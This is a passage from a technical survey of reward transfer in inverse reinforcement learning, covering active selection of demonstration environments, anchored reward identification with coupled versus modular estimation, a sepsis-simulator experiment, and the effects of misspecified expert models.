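The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up that visits the environments in turn (round-robin). In theory, the warm-up should last until the smallest eigenvalue of S_k on the joint identifiable subspace reaches 2C²ρ_n². The constant C = T(T + 1)B_φ/τ limits how quickly the curvature can change with w, and B_φ is the largest length of a feature vector. After the warm-up, each Hessian at the estimate is within a factor of e of the true one, and each estimated gain is within a factor of e² (about 7.4) of the true gain.

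From then on, the algorithm always collects the next demonstrations in the environment with the largest estimated gain. Suppose the list contains the two toy sources at β = 0.01 and the toy target, and the learner has visited each of them once. The true gains are then 0.73 for the first source, 0.37 for the second and almost exactly 1 for the target. With accurate estimates, the algorithm picks the target first. The target's gain then falls to 0.5, so the algorithm picks the first source next. It keeps alternating between these two and never returns to the second source, because they reveal everything the second source does, and more efficiently.

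This selection step is cheap. To estimate the Hessians, the algorithm simulates trajectories with policies that it has already trained while fitting the reward.

### How fast the regret falls

Theorem 3.6 covers every environment on the list. If the warm-up takes at most half of the n rounds, and m is at most d⋆T²/τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final regret is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

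up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but does not appear in this rate.

The proof tracks the determinant of S_k restricted to the joint identifiable subspace. Visiting an environment with gain g multiplies this determinant by at least 1 + g. Each Hessian has bounded size, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about d_U log k over k rounds, and the gains of the chosen environments can't add up to much more than that. S_k only grows, so no environment's gain rises, and the rule always picks an environment whose gain is close to the largest. After k active rounds, every gain is therefore at most of order d_U log k / k. Multiplying by the squared radius gives the theorem.

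Under round-robin, after j visits to an environment, S_k contains j copies of its Hessian, so its gain is at most 1/j. Each of the |𝒫| environments is visited about n/|𝒫| times, so every gain falls to about |𝒫|/n, and the regret to about d⋆|𝒫|/(nm). Ignoring logarithms, active selection has a better guarantee if the list has more than d_U environments. For shorter lists, it matches the round-robin guarantee up to a constant factor, because at least one environment gets at least the average number of visits, and its gain was close to the largest when the learner last chose it.

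Theorem 3.7 extends the result to a target P that is not on the list. The regret is then at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g_⊥(P) B_w²,

again up to logarithmic factors, where B_w limits the length of w. The quantity g_⊥(P) is the largest curvature of the target in any direction that no environment on the list can reveal. More demonstrations from these environments don't reduce this second term. It plays the same role as D² sin²θ_max in the single-source theorem, and with one source it is at most B_w² times the target's largest curvature times sin²θ_max.

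This short form of the theorem omits two factors that depend on the target. One multiplies the first term. It is the largest ratio, over directions in the joint identifiable subspace, of the target's curvature to the highest curvature among the listed environments in the same direction. This factor is at most 1 if the target is on the list. If the list consists of the two sources, the factor for the toy target is the ratio we computed earlier, about 1.4 at β = 0.75 and about 5,900 at β = 0.01.

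The other factor multiplies both terms and can grow exponentially with C B_w sin α, where α is the largest angle between the directions that matter in the target and the joint identifiable subspace. In the paper's experiments, C is 202,000 and B_w is 1, so this factor is guaranteed to be harmless only if sin α is below about 0.0000025. If the listed environments together determine the reward up to a constant, α and the bias are both zero for every target.

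### Random environments

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained ten deterministic transition laws. The learner could request 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, one per round, from an expert with a temperature of 0.05. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

Besides the equivalent, similar and uniformly diverse sets described earlier, a fourth kind, "arbitrarily diverse", contains some laws that resemble others and some that are isolated. The search for uniformly diverse sets fell well short of its 45° target. Their second angle averaged only about 2°, compared with 33° for the arbitrarily diverse sets.

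The experiments use a version of the gain that accounts for all directions instead of only the worst one. Theorem 3.6 also covers this version. The warm-up lasted a third of the budget, and a second variant skipped it. Besides environment design and round-robin, the comparison included four other methods. Three of them, behavioral cloning, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and the adversarial imitation method GAIL, used a single environment. The fourth, RIME, learns one policy from demonstrations in several environments and applies it everywhere.

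With equivalent environments, all methods did about equally well, as expected. In the more diverse sets, the methods that used a single environment stopped improving. The table gives 100 times the worst regret over 1,000 new environments with random transitions. Regret is summed over the 100 steps, and the standard errors are at most 0.42.

| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
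|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioral cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, the choice of environment made little difference, and active selection visited the environments about equally often. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, active selection cut the regret by about a third compared with round-robin. There it mostly visited the most isolated environment and those most similar to the rest of the set.

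Cloning the expert's policy transferred better than a reward learned from a single environment, as in the toy problem. GAIL did worst, which fits the earlier observation that the reward in adversarial imitation doesn't have to resemble the expert's.

### Mazes, including unsolvable ones

The second test used sets of 100 random mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The expert could move in four directions or wait, and received a reward only for waiting at one of three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. Active selection also did better than round-robin and environment design on sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

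The worst-case rates don't explain this advantage, because they favor active selection only if the list has more than d_U environments. A single random environment with 20 states and 5 actions reveals at least 80 directions, and each set had only ten environments. A nearly empty maze reveals well over 100 directions, which is about the number of mazes or more. The advantage must come from some environments being more useful than others, which the worst-case rates don't account for.

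In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal, yet active selection often picked these mazes. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes "yield no information at all", and their rule avoids them because all policies do about equally well there.

An expert with an entropy bonus moves at random in a maze without reachable goals, and this behavior reveals that the reward is constant over all the cells the expert can reach. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, so random choices show that all five actions in a cell are worth the same. One step earlier, random choices show that neighboring cells are worth the same too.

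An indifferent expert is also the most sensitive to small changes in the reward, because the curvature is highest when the expert has no preference, as in the one-state example. In a solvable maze, the expert walks almost straight to a goal and waits there, so it makes few close decisions and visits few cells. Knowing that ordinary cells are worthless helps in other mazes, because a small mistaken reward for waiting in one of them could stop an agent on its way to a goal. The test also favors unsolvable mazes somewhat, because they count toward the worst-case regret and an agent that isn't random enough in them loses entropy.

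### Why skipping the warm-up worked

Active selection did best without any warm-up, although the theorems require one. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, spending a third of the budget on a warm-up raised the worst-case regret over the training set by about 15%, and using round-robin for the whole budget roughly tripled it.

For the random environments, with 99 identifiable directions and 95% confidence, the theoretical warm-up would take more than two billion demonstrations, even if each one carried as much information as possible. It is this long because it has to guarantee that no Hessian is off by more than a factor of e, whatever the true reward is. But the learner only needs to rank the environments roughly to choose well.

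Part of the ranking doesn't depend on the reward. The directions that an environment can reveal are the same for every w, so the learner can work them out before the first demonstration. An environment's gain is very large if it reveals a direction that the demonstrations haven't covered yet. (The experiments add a small constant to S_k to keep the gain finite.) The active rule therefore tends to cover the missing directions first. The warm-up has the same purpose, but the active rule doesn't use demonstrations on redundant environments.

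Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, with every Hessian computed at w = 0. The best version of this offline rule had a regret of 12.64 (on the table's scale) in the arbitrarily diverse sets, almost the same as active selection, but in the mazes the rule did worse than round-robin. A likely reason is that reward differences in the random environments are about as large as the temperature, so the expert's behavior is fairly close to the random behavior at w = 0. In a maze, a single step at a goal is typically worth several times the temperature, so an expert who can reach a goal behaves very differently from random.

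## Does it help to use data from the target while learning the reward?

Often we can't choose where the expert acts, but we know where we will use the reward and have recordings from there. For example, a company might have recordings of expert drivers on a closed test track and of ordinary traffic on the city streets where its cars will drive. The street recordings show how traffic responds to a driver's actions but contain no information about the expert's reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study whether such recordings can still make transfer more accurate.

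In this setting, the transition law, discount factor and temperature may all differ between the source (subscript 1) and the target (subscript 2). The learner has n₁ transitions generated by an expert in the source and n₂ transitions generated by any policy in the target. Rewards are in units of the source temperature, so τ₁ = 1.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

The target recordings don't reduce the ambiguity that a single expert leaves, so Hao and colleagues remove it with an anchor condition. They assume that we know the reward of one action, a₀, in every state:

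r(s,a₀) = g(s).

In a hospital, a₀ could be giving no treatment. The condition can also fix a weighted average of the rewards of several actions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that exactly one reward fits the expert and satisfies such a condition. With a single anchor action, the proof is short. Every reward that fits has the form log π^E + (E − γ₁P₁)v, so the condition requires

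v(s) = g(s) − log π^E(a₀|s) + γ₁(P₁v)(s,a₀).

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g(s) − log π^E(a₀|s) at each step. It has exactly one solution because γ₁ is less than 1, so to learn the reward we only have to estimate the expert's policy and solve a linear equation.

Hao and colleagues measure regret against the reward that the anchor condition selects, which is the expert's own reward only if g is correct. The choice of g matters a lot in the first toy source, where actions have no effect and the expert picks them at random, so the selected reward is g(s) for both actions, whatever g is. Setting g to 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 gives r^E, setting it to 0 in both states gives the zero reward, and setting it to 0 and −1 gives the reversed reward. In the toy target, the regret under r^E is then 0, 0.018 and 0.481 respectively, while the regret under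 the selected reward is zero in all three cases.

An error in g changes the selected reward by an element of the source's shaping subspace, and more data do not reduce this change. The length of this change replaces the diameter D in the single-source angle bound. The change can be much larger than the error in g. For example, suppose that the expert acts under the toy target's law, where action 0 never leaves a state, and that action 0 is the anchor. If g is too high by 1 in state 0 and too low by 1 in state 1, the potentials are wrong by 10 and −10, so the reward for crossing is wrong by 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

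Economists have long used anchor conditions, usually setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, tested a similar assumption in a model of US farmland: that some of the costs of switching between land uses are zero. They used resale prices as an independent measure of what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected the assumption. The model predicted the same long-run response to crop returns with or without it. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertilizer tax, the two versions predicted responses in different directions.

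When no anchor is credible, one can compute a range of predictions instead. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes this range over all payoff functions that fit the data and satisfy milder conditions, such as positive costs. It reexamines a study that ranked three kinds of export subsidy by their returns and put subsidies for entry costs last. That ranking depended on the assumption that a firm recovers the same amount in every state when it stops exporting. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could be the best of the three.

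### Solving the two problems in turn or together

Once g is fixed, transfer amounts to solving two equations. Hao and colleagues write the source equation for a function q₁, which is related to the potential above by q₁(s,a₀) = −v(s):

q₁(s,a) = log π^E(a|s) − g(s) + γ₁E₁[q₁(s′,a₀)].

The reward is r(s,a) = q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,a₀) + g(s), and it enters the target equation:

q₂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

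Here E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in the source and the target, and V₂ is the optimal regularized value in the target, which is a function of q₂. The softmax of q₂/τ₂ is the policy for the target. (These formulas assume entropy regularization. The paper also allows a penalty for departing from any known reference policy.)

The residual of an equation is its right-hand side minus its left-hand side. The modular method first finds a q₁ that makes the source residual small, computes the reward from it, and then solves the target equation with this reward held fixed. The coupled method finds q₁ and q₂ together. Both methods replace the averages E₁ and E₂ with averages over the data. With unlimited data and an exact solution, they give the same answer.

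A pair of equations with one unknown each shows how they differ otherwise. Let x stand for q₁ and y for q₂, with

x = 1 + 0.9x and y = x + 0.5y.

The solution is x = 10 and y = 20. Suppose the search for x stops early, at 9.5. The modular method plugs in this value and gets y = 19. The error of 0.5 in x causes an error of 1 in y, and halving the first error would halve the second. Hao and colleagues call this a first-order effect.

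The source residual contains enough information to undo the error. At x = 9.5 it is 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 9.5 = 0.05, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, exactly the missing amount. If we add this correction to the target equation, we get

y = x + (1 − 0.1x)/0.1 + 0.5y = 10 + 0.5y.

The terms in x cancel, so y is 20 wherever the search for x stopped.

The coupled method makes this correction without computing it separately. It solves a problem with a multiplier for each equation:

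min over x, y of max over l₁, l₂ of ½y² + l₁(1 − 0.1x) + l₂(x − 0.5y).

At the solution, the slope in x must be zero, which requires l₁ = 10 l₂. The terms −0.1 l₁x and l₂x then cancel, so a small error in x has no effect on the objective. In the modular method, l₁ comes from a separate source problem that doesn't involve l₂, so nothing cancels the term l₂x.

In the full problem, the corresponding correction is the source residual accumulated over future steps in which the agent always takes a₀. Some second-order errors remain because V₂ is not linear in q₂. Theorem 5.2 of the paper lists the first-order errors in q₂. Both methods have one from the estimated source transitions and one from the estimated target transitions, and the modular method has a third from the source residual.

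Coupling can't correct an error in the estimated transitions. Suppose we estimate 0.89 from the data instead of 0.9 in the first equation. The corrected target equation becomes y = 1/0.11 + 0.5y, so y = 18.2. A modular method that solves the estimated source equation exactly also gets 18.2. If it stops early at x = 9.5, it gets 19, which is closer to the truth because the two errors partly offset each other. In the paper's large-sample formulas, too, the modular method has the larger variance only if its residual error doesn't offset enough of the error from the source transitions. Hao and colleagues point out that coupling does not do better in every finite sample.

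The paper's main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known. Estimating it adds another first-order error to both methods, because log π^E appears in the source equation. The paper derives a further correction for a policy that has not fully fitted the data, but the coupled method in the experiments does not include it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes a related approach, deriving the influence function (a standard tool for first-order corrections) for the average optimal value under an anchored reward and a new discount factor.

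### What the finite-sample bounds require

Theorem 6.2 bounds the error in q₂ for any sample size. It assumes that the learner searches finite sets of candidate functions and multipliers, that all of them are bounded, and that they include the true solutions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coupled method then satisfies

‖q̂₂ − q₂‖² ≤ 4M₁√(2 log(2N₁/δ)/n₁) + 4M₂√(2 log(2N₂/δ)/n₂),

where the norm averages over the target data. N₁ and N₂ count the combinations of candidates in each part of the problem. For the modular method, the theorem gives a bound of the same form with 8 in place of 4, 4N in place of 2N, and a different M₁. The coupled method has a larger N₂, because it searches for q₁ and q₂ together.

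M₁ and M₂ contain coverage constants, which measure how well the data cover the states and actions that matter. Each constant is the maximum of a ratio over all state-action pairs (in the last row, over all states).

| Constant | Ratio | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| κ₂ | Visits by the best target policy to visits in the target data | Both |
| κ₁ | Visits by an agent that always takes a₀ in the source to visits in the source data | Both |
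| κ₁₂ | Visits by the best target policy to visits in the source data | Coupled |
| χ₂₁ | Visits in the target data to visits in the source data | Modular |
| 1/π^E(a₀\|s) | One to the expert's probability of taking the anchor action | Both |

The coupled bound requires the source data to cover what the best target policy visits. This is demanding, but the modular bound requires at least as much, because if the source data cover the target data and the target data cover the best target policy, then the source data also cover that policy, with κ₁₂ at most κ₂χ₂₁. The modular bound also requires the target data to cover the range of policies between the best one and the one its estimated reward produces. An earlier guarantee for transferring rewards learned from recorded data, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), also assumes a constant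 that links the source data to the target.

In the first toy source, the expert spends 27.5% of its discounted time in state 1, and the best policy in the toy target spends 94% of its discounted time there, so κ₁₂ is about 3.4. The constant can be much larger if the best target policy takes actions that the expert avoids. For the earlier expert who crossed to state 1 about once in a million steps, κ₁₂ would be at least 100,000 if the best target policy spent a tenth of its time taking that action. The coverage constants can therefore contain the same exponential factor as 1/σ in the angle bounds.

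It isn't clear from the theorem which method is better. The modular M₁ contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ₂). But the coupled M₁ contains a bound B₂ on the size of q₂ instead of a bound on q₁, and B₂ typically also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ₂).

To turn the error in q₂ into regret, Theorem 6.4 assumes that the best target policy takes every action with probability at least π_min. The regret, summed over steps, is then at most C‖q̂₂ − q₂‖, with

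C = B₂√(|A|κ₂) / [(1 − γ₂)τ₂√π_min].

The squared error falls as 1/√n when both datasets grow together, so this regret bound falls only as n^(−1/4). Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. When the learner must estimate the expert's policy from n_b demonstrations, the paper's bound on the error in q₂ has an extra term that falls as n_b^(−1/4).

We can improve the conversion by using the earlier formula, which expresses regret as τ₂ times an average KL divergence. For softmax policies, the divergence in each state is at most the square of the largest error in q₂ there, divided by 2τ₂². The regret is therefore at most proportional to the squared error, and the bound falls as 1/√n. This argument requires the target data to cover the states the learned policy visits, rather than those the best policy visits.

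### The sepsis experiment

Hao and colleagues test both methods on Michael Oberst and David Sontag's simulator of sepsis treatment, reduced to 128 patient states. The eight actions are the combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The target has slightly different dynamics, with next-state probabilities that differ by a total variation distance of 0.015 on average across states and actions, and 0.026 at most. The discount factor also changes, from 0.95 to 0.975. The anchor action is no treatment.

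The target data contain 25,000 episodes of 20 steps each, and the source data contain between 2,500 and 12,500 episodes. The table shows the results for 2,500 source episodes, averaged over ten draws of the data with ten training runs each. The error in V₂ is an unweighted average over states.

| | τ₂ = 0.05 | τ₂ = 0.2 | τ₂ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, modular | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Regret, coupled | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |
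| Squared error in q₂, modular | 5.41 | 4.06 | 1.60 |
| Squared error in q₂, coupled | 3.17 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| Squared error in V₂, modular | 83.4 | 72.8 | 22.6 |
| Squared error in V₂, coupled | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

Coupling reduces the squared error in V₂ by a factor of about 8 to 12 but lowers the regret by only 1% to 4%. At τ₂ = 0.4, the difference in regret is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. An error that is the same for every action in a state changes V₂ but not the policy, which probably explains most of the contrast. Coupling is therefore much more useful for predicting how well patients will do under a policy than for finding the policy.

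The coupled method's advantage shrinks as the source data grow, as the theory predicts if more data also reduce the source residual. In a second experiment, where the dynamics differed about six times as much, the coupled method still did better on the target measures.

The theoretical guarantee is far too loose to explain these results. At τ₂ = 0.05, the best policy's top action has an average probability of 0.844, so in some state another action has a probability of at most 0.022. This makes C at least 15,000 times B₂. With the coupled method's measured error in q₂, the regret bound is at least 27,000 times B₂. Hao and colleagues shift the rewards to be nonnegative, so even an agent that picks treatments at random has a regret of at most B₂.

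The experiment also does not show how much of the gain requires coupling. If every state-action pair appears in the source data, the equations estimated from the data have a single exact solution, the same for both methods. With 128 states, finding the potential v means solving one linear system with 128 unknowns. Hao and colleagues instead trained both methods by gradient steps from noisy starting values, and reported that further training made no material difference. The gap must therefore come from residuals that remained after training, or from pairs missing from the source data. A modular method that solves the linear system directly would help separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

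The regret also does not measure how patients would fare. The simulator gives a reward of 1 for a discharge and −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal. Both are judged from the next state, so a treatment's average reward changes with the dynamics. Hao and colleagues use this reward to construct the expert and to set g, but they measure regret in the target with the anchored reward from the source, which stays fixed.

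### What happens to the reward itself

A method can learn a better policy for the target without learning a more accurate reward. Hao and colleagues tried a variant that starts from the modular solution and learns corrections to q₁ and q₂ together. At τ₂ = 0.05 and 2,500 source episodes, its regret matched the coupled method's, but its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method and 4.8 for the coupled one. The reward formula subtracts q₁(s,a₀) from q₁(s,a), so an error in q₁ for the anchor action affects the reward of every other action in that state. The variant's squared error in q₁ for no treatment was 489, four times that of the coupled method.

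The reward that the coupled method learns depends on a penalty on the size of q₁, which had a weight of 100 in the main experiment. Theorem 6.2 covers the method without this penalty. When Hao and colleagues removed it, the regret and the error in q₂ remained competitive with the modular method's, but the errors in q₁ and the reward grew substantially.

A reward with such errors may fail in a third environment. The modular method learns its reward without target data, so we can reuse that reward wherever the anchor condition holds. The coupled method needs target data while it learns the reward, and it must solve the source problem again for each new target.

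## What happens when the expert or the regularizer does not match the model?

The bounds so far assume that the expert is exactly optimal for a regularized objective and that the learner knows the regularizer and its temperature. Real experts make mistakes, and the learner cannot observe their temperature directly.

### Experts who make mistakes

In an appendix, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) let each expert deviate from the optimal policy if this changes the score J by at most ε_mis under every reward in the class. Their theorems then hold with ε̂ + 2Kε_mis in place of ε̂, where K is the number of experts. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not ε_mis, and the two-source bound multiplies both terms by 1/[ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]. For the toy sources at β = 0.75, the smallest multiplier we found was about 410. With this multiplier and K = 2, an ε_mis of 0.0001 adds 4 × 0.0001 × 410 ≈ 0.16 to the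 bound.

ε_mis can also be much larger than what the mistake costs the expert. Suppose an expert in the toy target acts with a temperature of 0.5 when the model says 1. Under r^E this costs only 0.003, because losses near the optimum are quadratic in the deviation. Under other rewards the score changes linearly, and for rewards between −1 and 1 the largest change is 0.027.

Villin and colleagues obtain a smaller error term from a stronger assumption. They assume that one slightly wrong parameter vector w̃ explains the expert's behavior in every environment. The demonstrations then agree with each other, and the learner can estimate w̃ as accurately as it would have estimated w^E. The regret in each listed environment is at most of order

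g_k(P) ρ_k² + ε_mis,

where ε_mis now stands for the expert's own largest regret in those environments. The learned reward eventually does about as well as the expert, with no multiplier on the mistake. The proof needs w̃ to be within 1/C of w^E, though, which is only about 0.000005 in the paper's experiments.

The multiplier applies again when the target is not one of the sources, because a mistake that causes a small loss in the sources may cause a large one elsewhere. In the toy sources at β = 0.01, an expert who wrongly prefers state 0 to state 1 loses only about 0.00001, but a learner that recovers this expert's reward perfectly has a regret of 0.481 in the toy target.

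### A misjudged temperature

If the expert's temperature is τ^E and the learner assumes τ, the rewards that fit the demonstrations are (τ/τ^E) r^E plus shaping, because scaling the reward and the temperature together does not change the optimal policy. For the same reason, demonstrations cannot reveal the error in any environment. Without outside knowledge of the temperature, even many well-chosen sources determine the reward only up to a constant and a positive scale.

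This is often harmless, because if the learner also trains the target agent at the assumed temperature τ, the two errors cancel and the agent behaves exactly as the expert would in the target. Villin and colleagues bound the resulting regret by (τ/τ^E − 1)² times the curvature in the direction of w^E. In the toy target, a learner that assumes τ = 1 when the expert's temperature is 0.5 learns 2r^E. Its agent crosses 91% of the time instead of 79%, with a regret of 0.003. If the expert's temperature is 2, the agent crosses 67% of the time, again with a regret of about 0.003. The scale matters more if we combine the learned reward with something in fixed units, such as a known fuel cost or the anchor values g.

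The error is worse if two experts have different temperatures and the learner assumes they are the same. Suppose that the toy reward includes an extra 1 for taking action 1 in state 0, and that β is 0.01. The first expert has a temperature of 1, the second has 1.1, and the learner assumes 1 for both. The log-odds for action 1 in state 0 are 1 for the first expert and 0.912 for the second. The learner attributes the whole difference of −0.088 to the second expert's slight control over the next state and divides it by γβ = 0.009. The reward it learns fits both experts perfectly, but it infers that state 1 is worse than state 0 by almost 10, when state 1 is really better by about 0.4.

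### A different kind of noise

The softmax itself may also be the wrong model. With entropy regularization, an expert's q* includes the entropy bonuses of all later steps. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually applies the softmax to ordinary optimal values instead, as if the expert didn't anticipate acting randomly later. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the rewards that explain a policy π^E are then

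τ log π^E(a|s) − τ log max_a′ π^E(a′|s) + shaping.

The entropy-regularized formula lacks the middle term, which depends only on the state, lies between 0 and τ log|A|, and is largest where the expert acts at random.

In the toy target at τ = 1, an expert of this second kind crosses 71% of the time. A learner that knows the reward depends only on the state, but assumes entropy regularization, infers that a step in state 1 is worth 0.65 more than a step in state 0. The true difference is 1. The estimate is too low because state 1 offers more room for random action, and the learner attributes part of the expert's preference for state 1 to that.

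### Performance judged without the regularizer

Even if the model of the expert is right, we may not care about the agent's entropy. Let the ordinary regret be the loss in expected reward alone, compared with the policy that maximizes expected reward. Let μ° be the occupancy measure of that policy in the target, and μ̂ that of the policy trained on the learned reward. With Shannon entropy, the bonus −h̄(μ) is an average of values between 0 and τ log|A|. Therefore

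⟨r^E, μ°⟩ ≤ J(r^E, μ°) and ⟨r^E, μ̂⟩ ≥ J(r^E, μ̂) − τ log|A|.

Subtracting, and using the fact that J(r^E, μ°) can't exceed the best possible J, gives

ordinary regret ≤ regularized regret + τ log|A|.

This is for averages over steps. If we sum discounted rewards instead, the last term is τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The extra term often overestimates the loss. In the toy target at τ = 1, the term is 0.69 but the actual loss is 0.012, because the best regularized policy spends 94% of its time in state 1 and the best ordinary policy spends 95%. Nearly all of the entropy bonus comes from state 1, where acting at random loses no reward.

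A lower temperature shrinks the extra term but makes the constants much larger. At τ = 0.1, the term is only 0.07, but the guaranteed multiplier on the fitting error is about 10⁹⁷. Most of that increase comes from σ, which depends on the expert's temperature, which we can't choose.

We can choose the temperature τ′ at which we train the target agent. For a reward error of length d, the guaranteed value of η gives an ordinary regret of at most

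d²H_γ²/(2ν_min τ′) + τ′ log|A|.

The best τ′ makes this bound d H_γ √(2 log|A|/ν_min), or about 53d in the toy problem. The linear bound for an agent with no entropy bonus is 2d. So if only ordinary reward counts, dropping the bonus in the target gives a better guarantee, although we still need the bonus to model the expert. However, the linear bound falls only with the square root of the fitting error. At β = 0.75, with the computed value of σ, guaranteeing an ordinary regret of 0.1 requires a fitting error of about 0.000004, compared with 0.0002 for a regularized regret of 0.1.

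### Experts without a regularizer

Suppose now that the expert always takes a best action and has no entropy bonus. Villin and colleagues note that such experts fall outside their framework, and that approximating them with a small τ makes the constants grow. The underlying difficulty is that the expert's choices no longer show by how much one action beats another. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, show that the rewards that fit are exactly

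r(s,a) = v(s) − γ(Pv)(s,a) − ζ(s,a),

where v is any potential, and ζ is zero for the actions the expert takes and any nonnegative number for the others. With entropy regularization, the set of rewards that fit has one dimension per state. For a deterministic expert it has one per state-action pair, as many as the whole space of rewards. In the toy target, the expert always crosses, whether a step in state 1 is worth 0.001 or 1,000.

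Metelli and colleagues assume a deterministic expert whose action the learner can query in any state. The learner can also sample any transition in the source, and it knows the target's dynamics. If r̂ replaces r in a target with discount factor γ′, they bound the regret, summed over steps, by 2/(1 − γ′) times the largest difference between the two rewards' optimal action values. That difference is at most ‖r − r̂‖_∞/(1 − γ′), where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The regret is therefore at most

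2‖r − r̂‖_∞/(1 − γ′)².

(The argument behind the linear bound gives the same result with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ′).) The paper also shows that, up to logarithmic factors, a number of samples of order

γ²R²|S||A| / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²]

is enough to estimate the whole set of rewards. Every reward in the true set then has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal action values in the target are within ε of its own, and vice versa.

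But an algorithm may pick a reward whose counterpart is not r^E. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every reward that fits the expert in the source also fits the policy the expert would follow in the target. They call this assumption unavoidable in their setting.

This assumption is very strong if the reward class is unrestricted. For any potential v, both (E − γP)v and its negative fit the source expert. If the expert's target policy is optimal under both, then all actions in each target state are equally good under either reward, so (E − γP)v is also a shaping change in the target. The assumption therefore requires the source and target to have the same shaping subspace, which means every principal angle between them is zero. The expert's source policy is then already optimal in the target, and we could simply clone it.

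The paper's experiments go beyond this case. In one, an obstacle in the middle of a three-by-three grid blocks the agent with probability 0.8 in the source and between 0 and 0.8 in the targets. Cloning did worse the more the target differed from the source, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy. The experiments used rewards that depend only on the state, and the assumption can be weaker for such a restricted class.

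### Choosing one reward from the set

If the data leave a large set of rewards and no further assumption is credible, Lazzati and Metelli choose the target policy with the lowest average regret over the set. For ordinary regret, this is the best policy for the average reward. The best achievable score under each reward doesn't depend on which policy we choose, and a policy's score is linear in the reward, so its average score over the set equals its score under the average reward.

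The set is unbounded, so the average depends on where we cut it off. The usual cutoff limits every entry to between −1 and 1, but a random reward from that cube makes some policies optimal more often than others. Lazzati and Metelli limit the optimal values and advantages instead, which makes all policies equally likely in the source, though not necessarily in another environment. The average reward then has a simple form, up to shift and scale:

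| Model of the expert | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal, no regularizer | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for other actions, 1/\|A\| in states the expert never visits |
| Entropy-regularized | log π^E(a\|s) |
| Softmax of ordinary values | log π^E(a\|s) − log max_a′ π^E(a′\|s) |

The second row follows from the earlier formula for the rewards that fit, τ log π^E + (E − γP)v. Under the cutoff, v ranges over a box centered on zero, so the shaping term (E − γP)v averages to zero and leaves τ log π^E. With an entropy bonus, training on this reward amounts to cloning the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli train the agent without the bonus, so it steers toward states where the expert's choices were predictable.

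In the source environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward is provably also optimal for r^E. In a new environment, a policy that is optimal for the average reward has the lowest average regret over the truncated set, and an error in estimating the average reward changes the best achievable value under that reward by at most the largest entry of the error divided by 1 − γ. Neither of these two properties limits the policy's regret under r^E in the new environment.

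Transfer can fail badly. In the second toy source at β = 0.75, the expert chooses action 0 in state 0 29% of the time and acts at random in state 1. Suppose the target swaps the two actions in state 0, so that action 0 crosses and action 1 stays. Under the reward log π^E, staying earns log 0.71 = −0.34 per step, while crossing earns −1.25 once and then −0.69 per step. The agent therefore stays in state 0 forever, and its ordinary regret is 0.45, the largest possible in this target. Cloning the expert's policy would give a regret of only 0.09.

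Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. When they reversed the effects of the four movement actions on a ten-by-ten grid, the resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions, even though these now led in the opposite direction.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over the set. Since r^E is in the set, this worst-case regret is an upper bound on the regret in the new environment. If r^E and −r^E are the only candidates in the toy target, a policy that spends a share x of its time in state 1 has an ordinary regret of 0.95 − x under r^E and x − 0.5 under −r^E. Choosing x = 0.725 limits both regrets to 0.225, while training on the wrong candidate gives a regret of 0.45.

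The bound may be too large to be useful, in which case the only remedy is more information about the reward. It can also be hard to compute, because finding the worst reward for a given policy means maximizing a convex function. The paper's main algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier problem of estimating how much the expert would prefer one given policy to another. In the paper's example, the true difference was 0.39 and the algorithm returned 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have given an error twice that maximum.

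### Large and continuous state spaces

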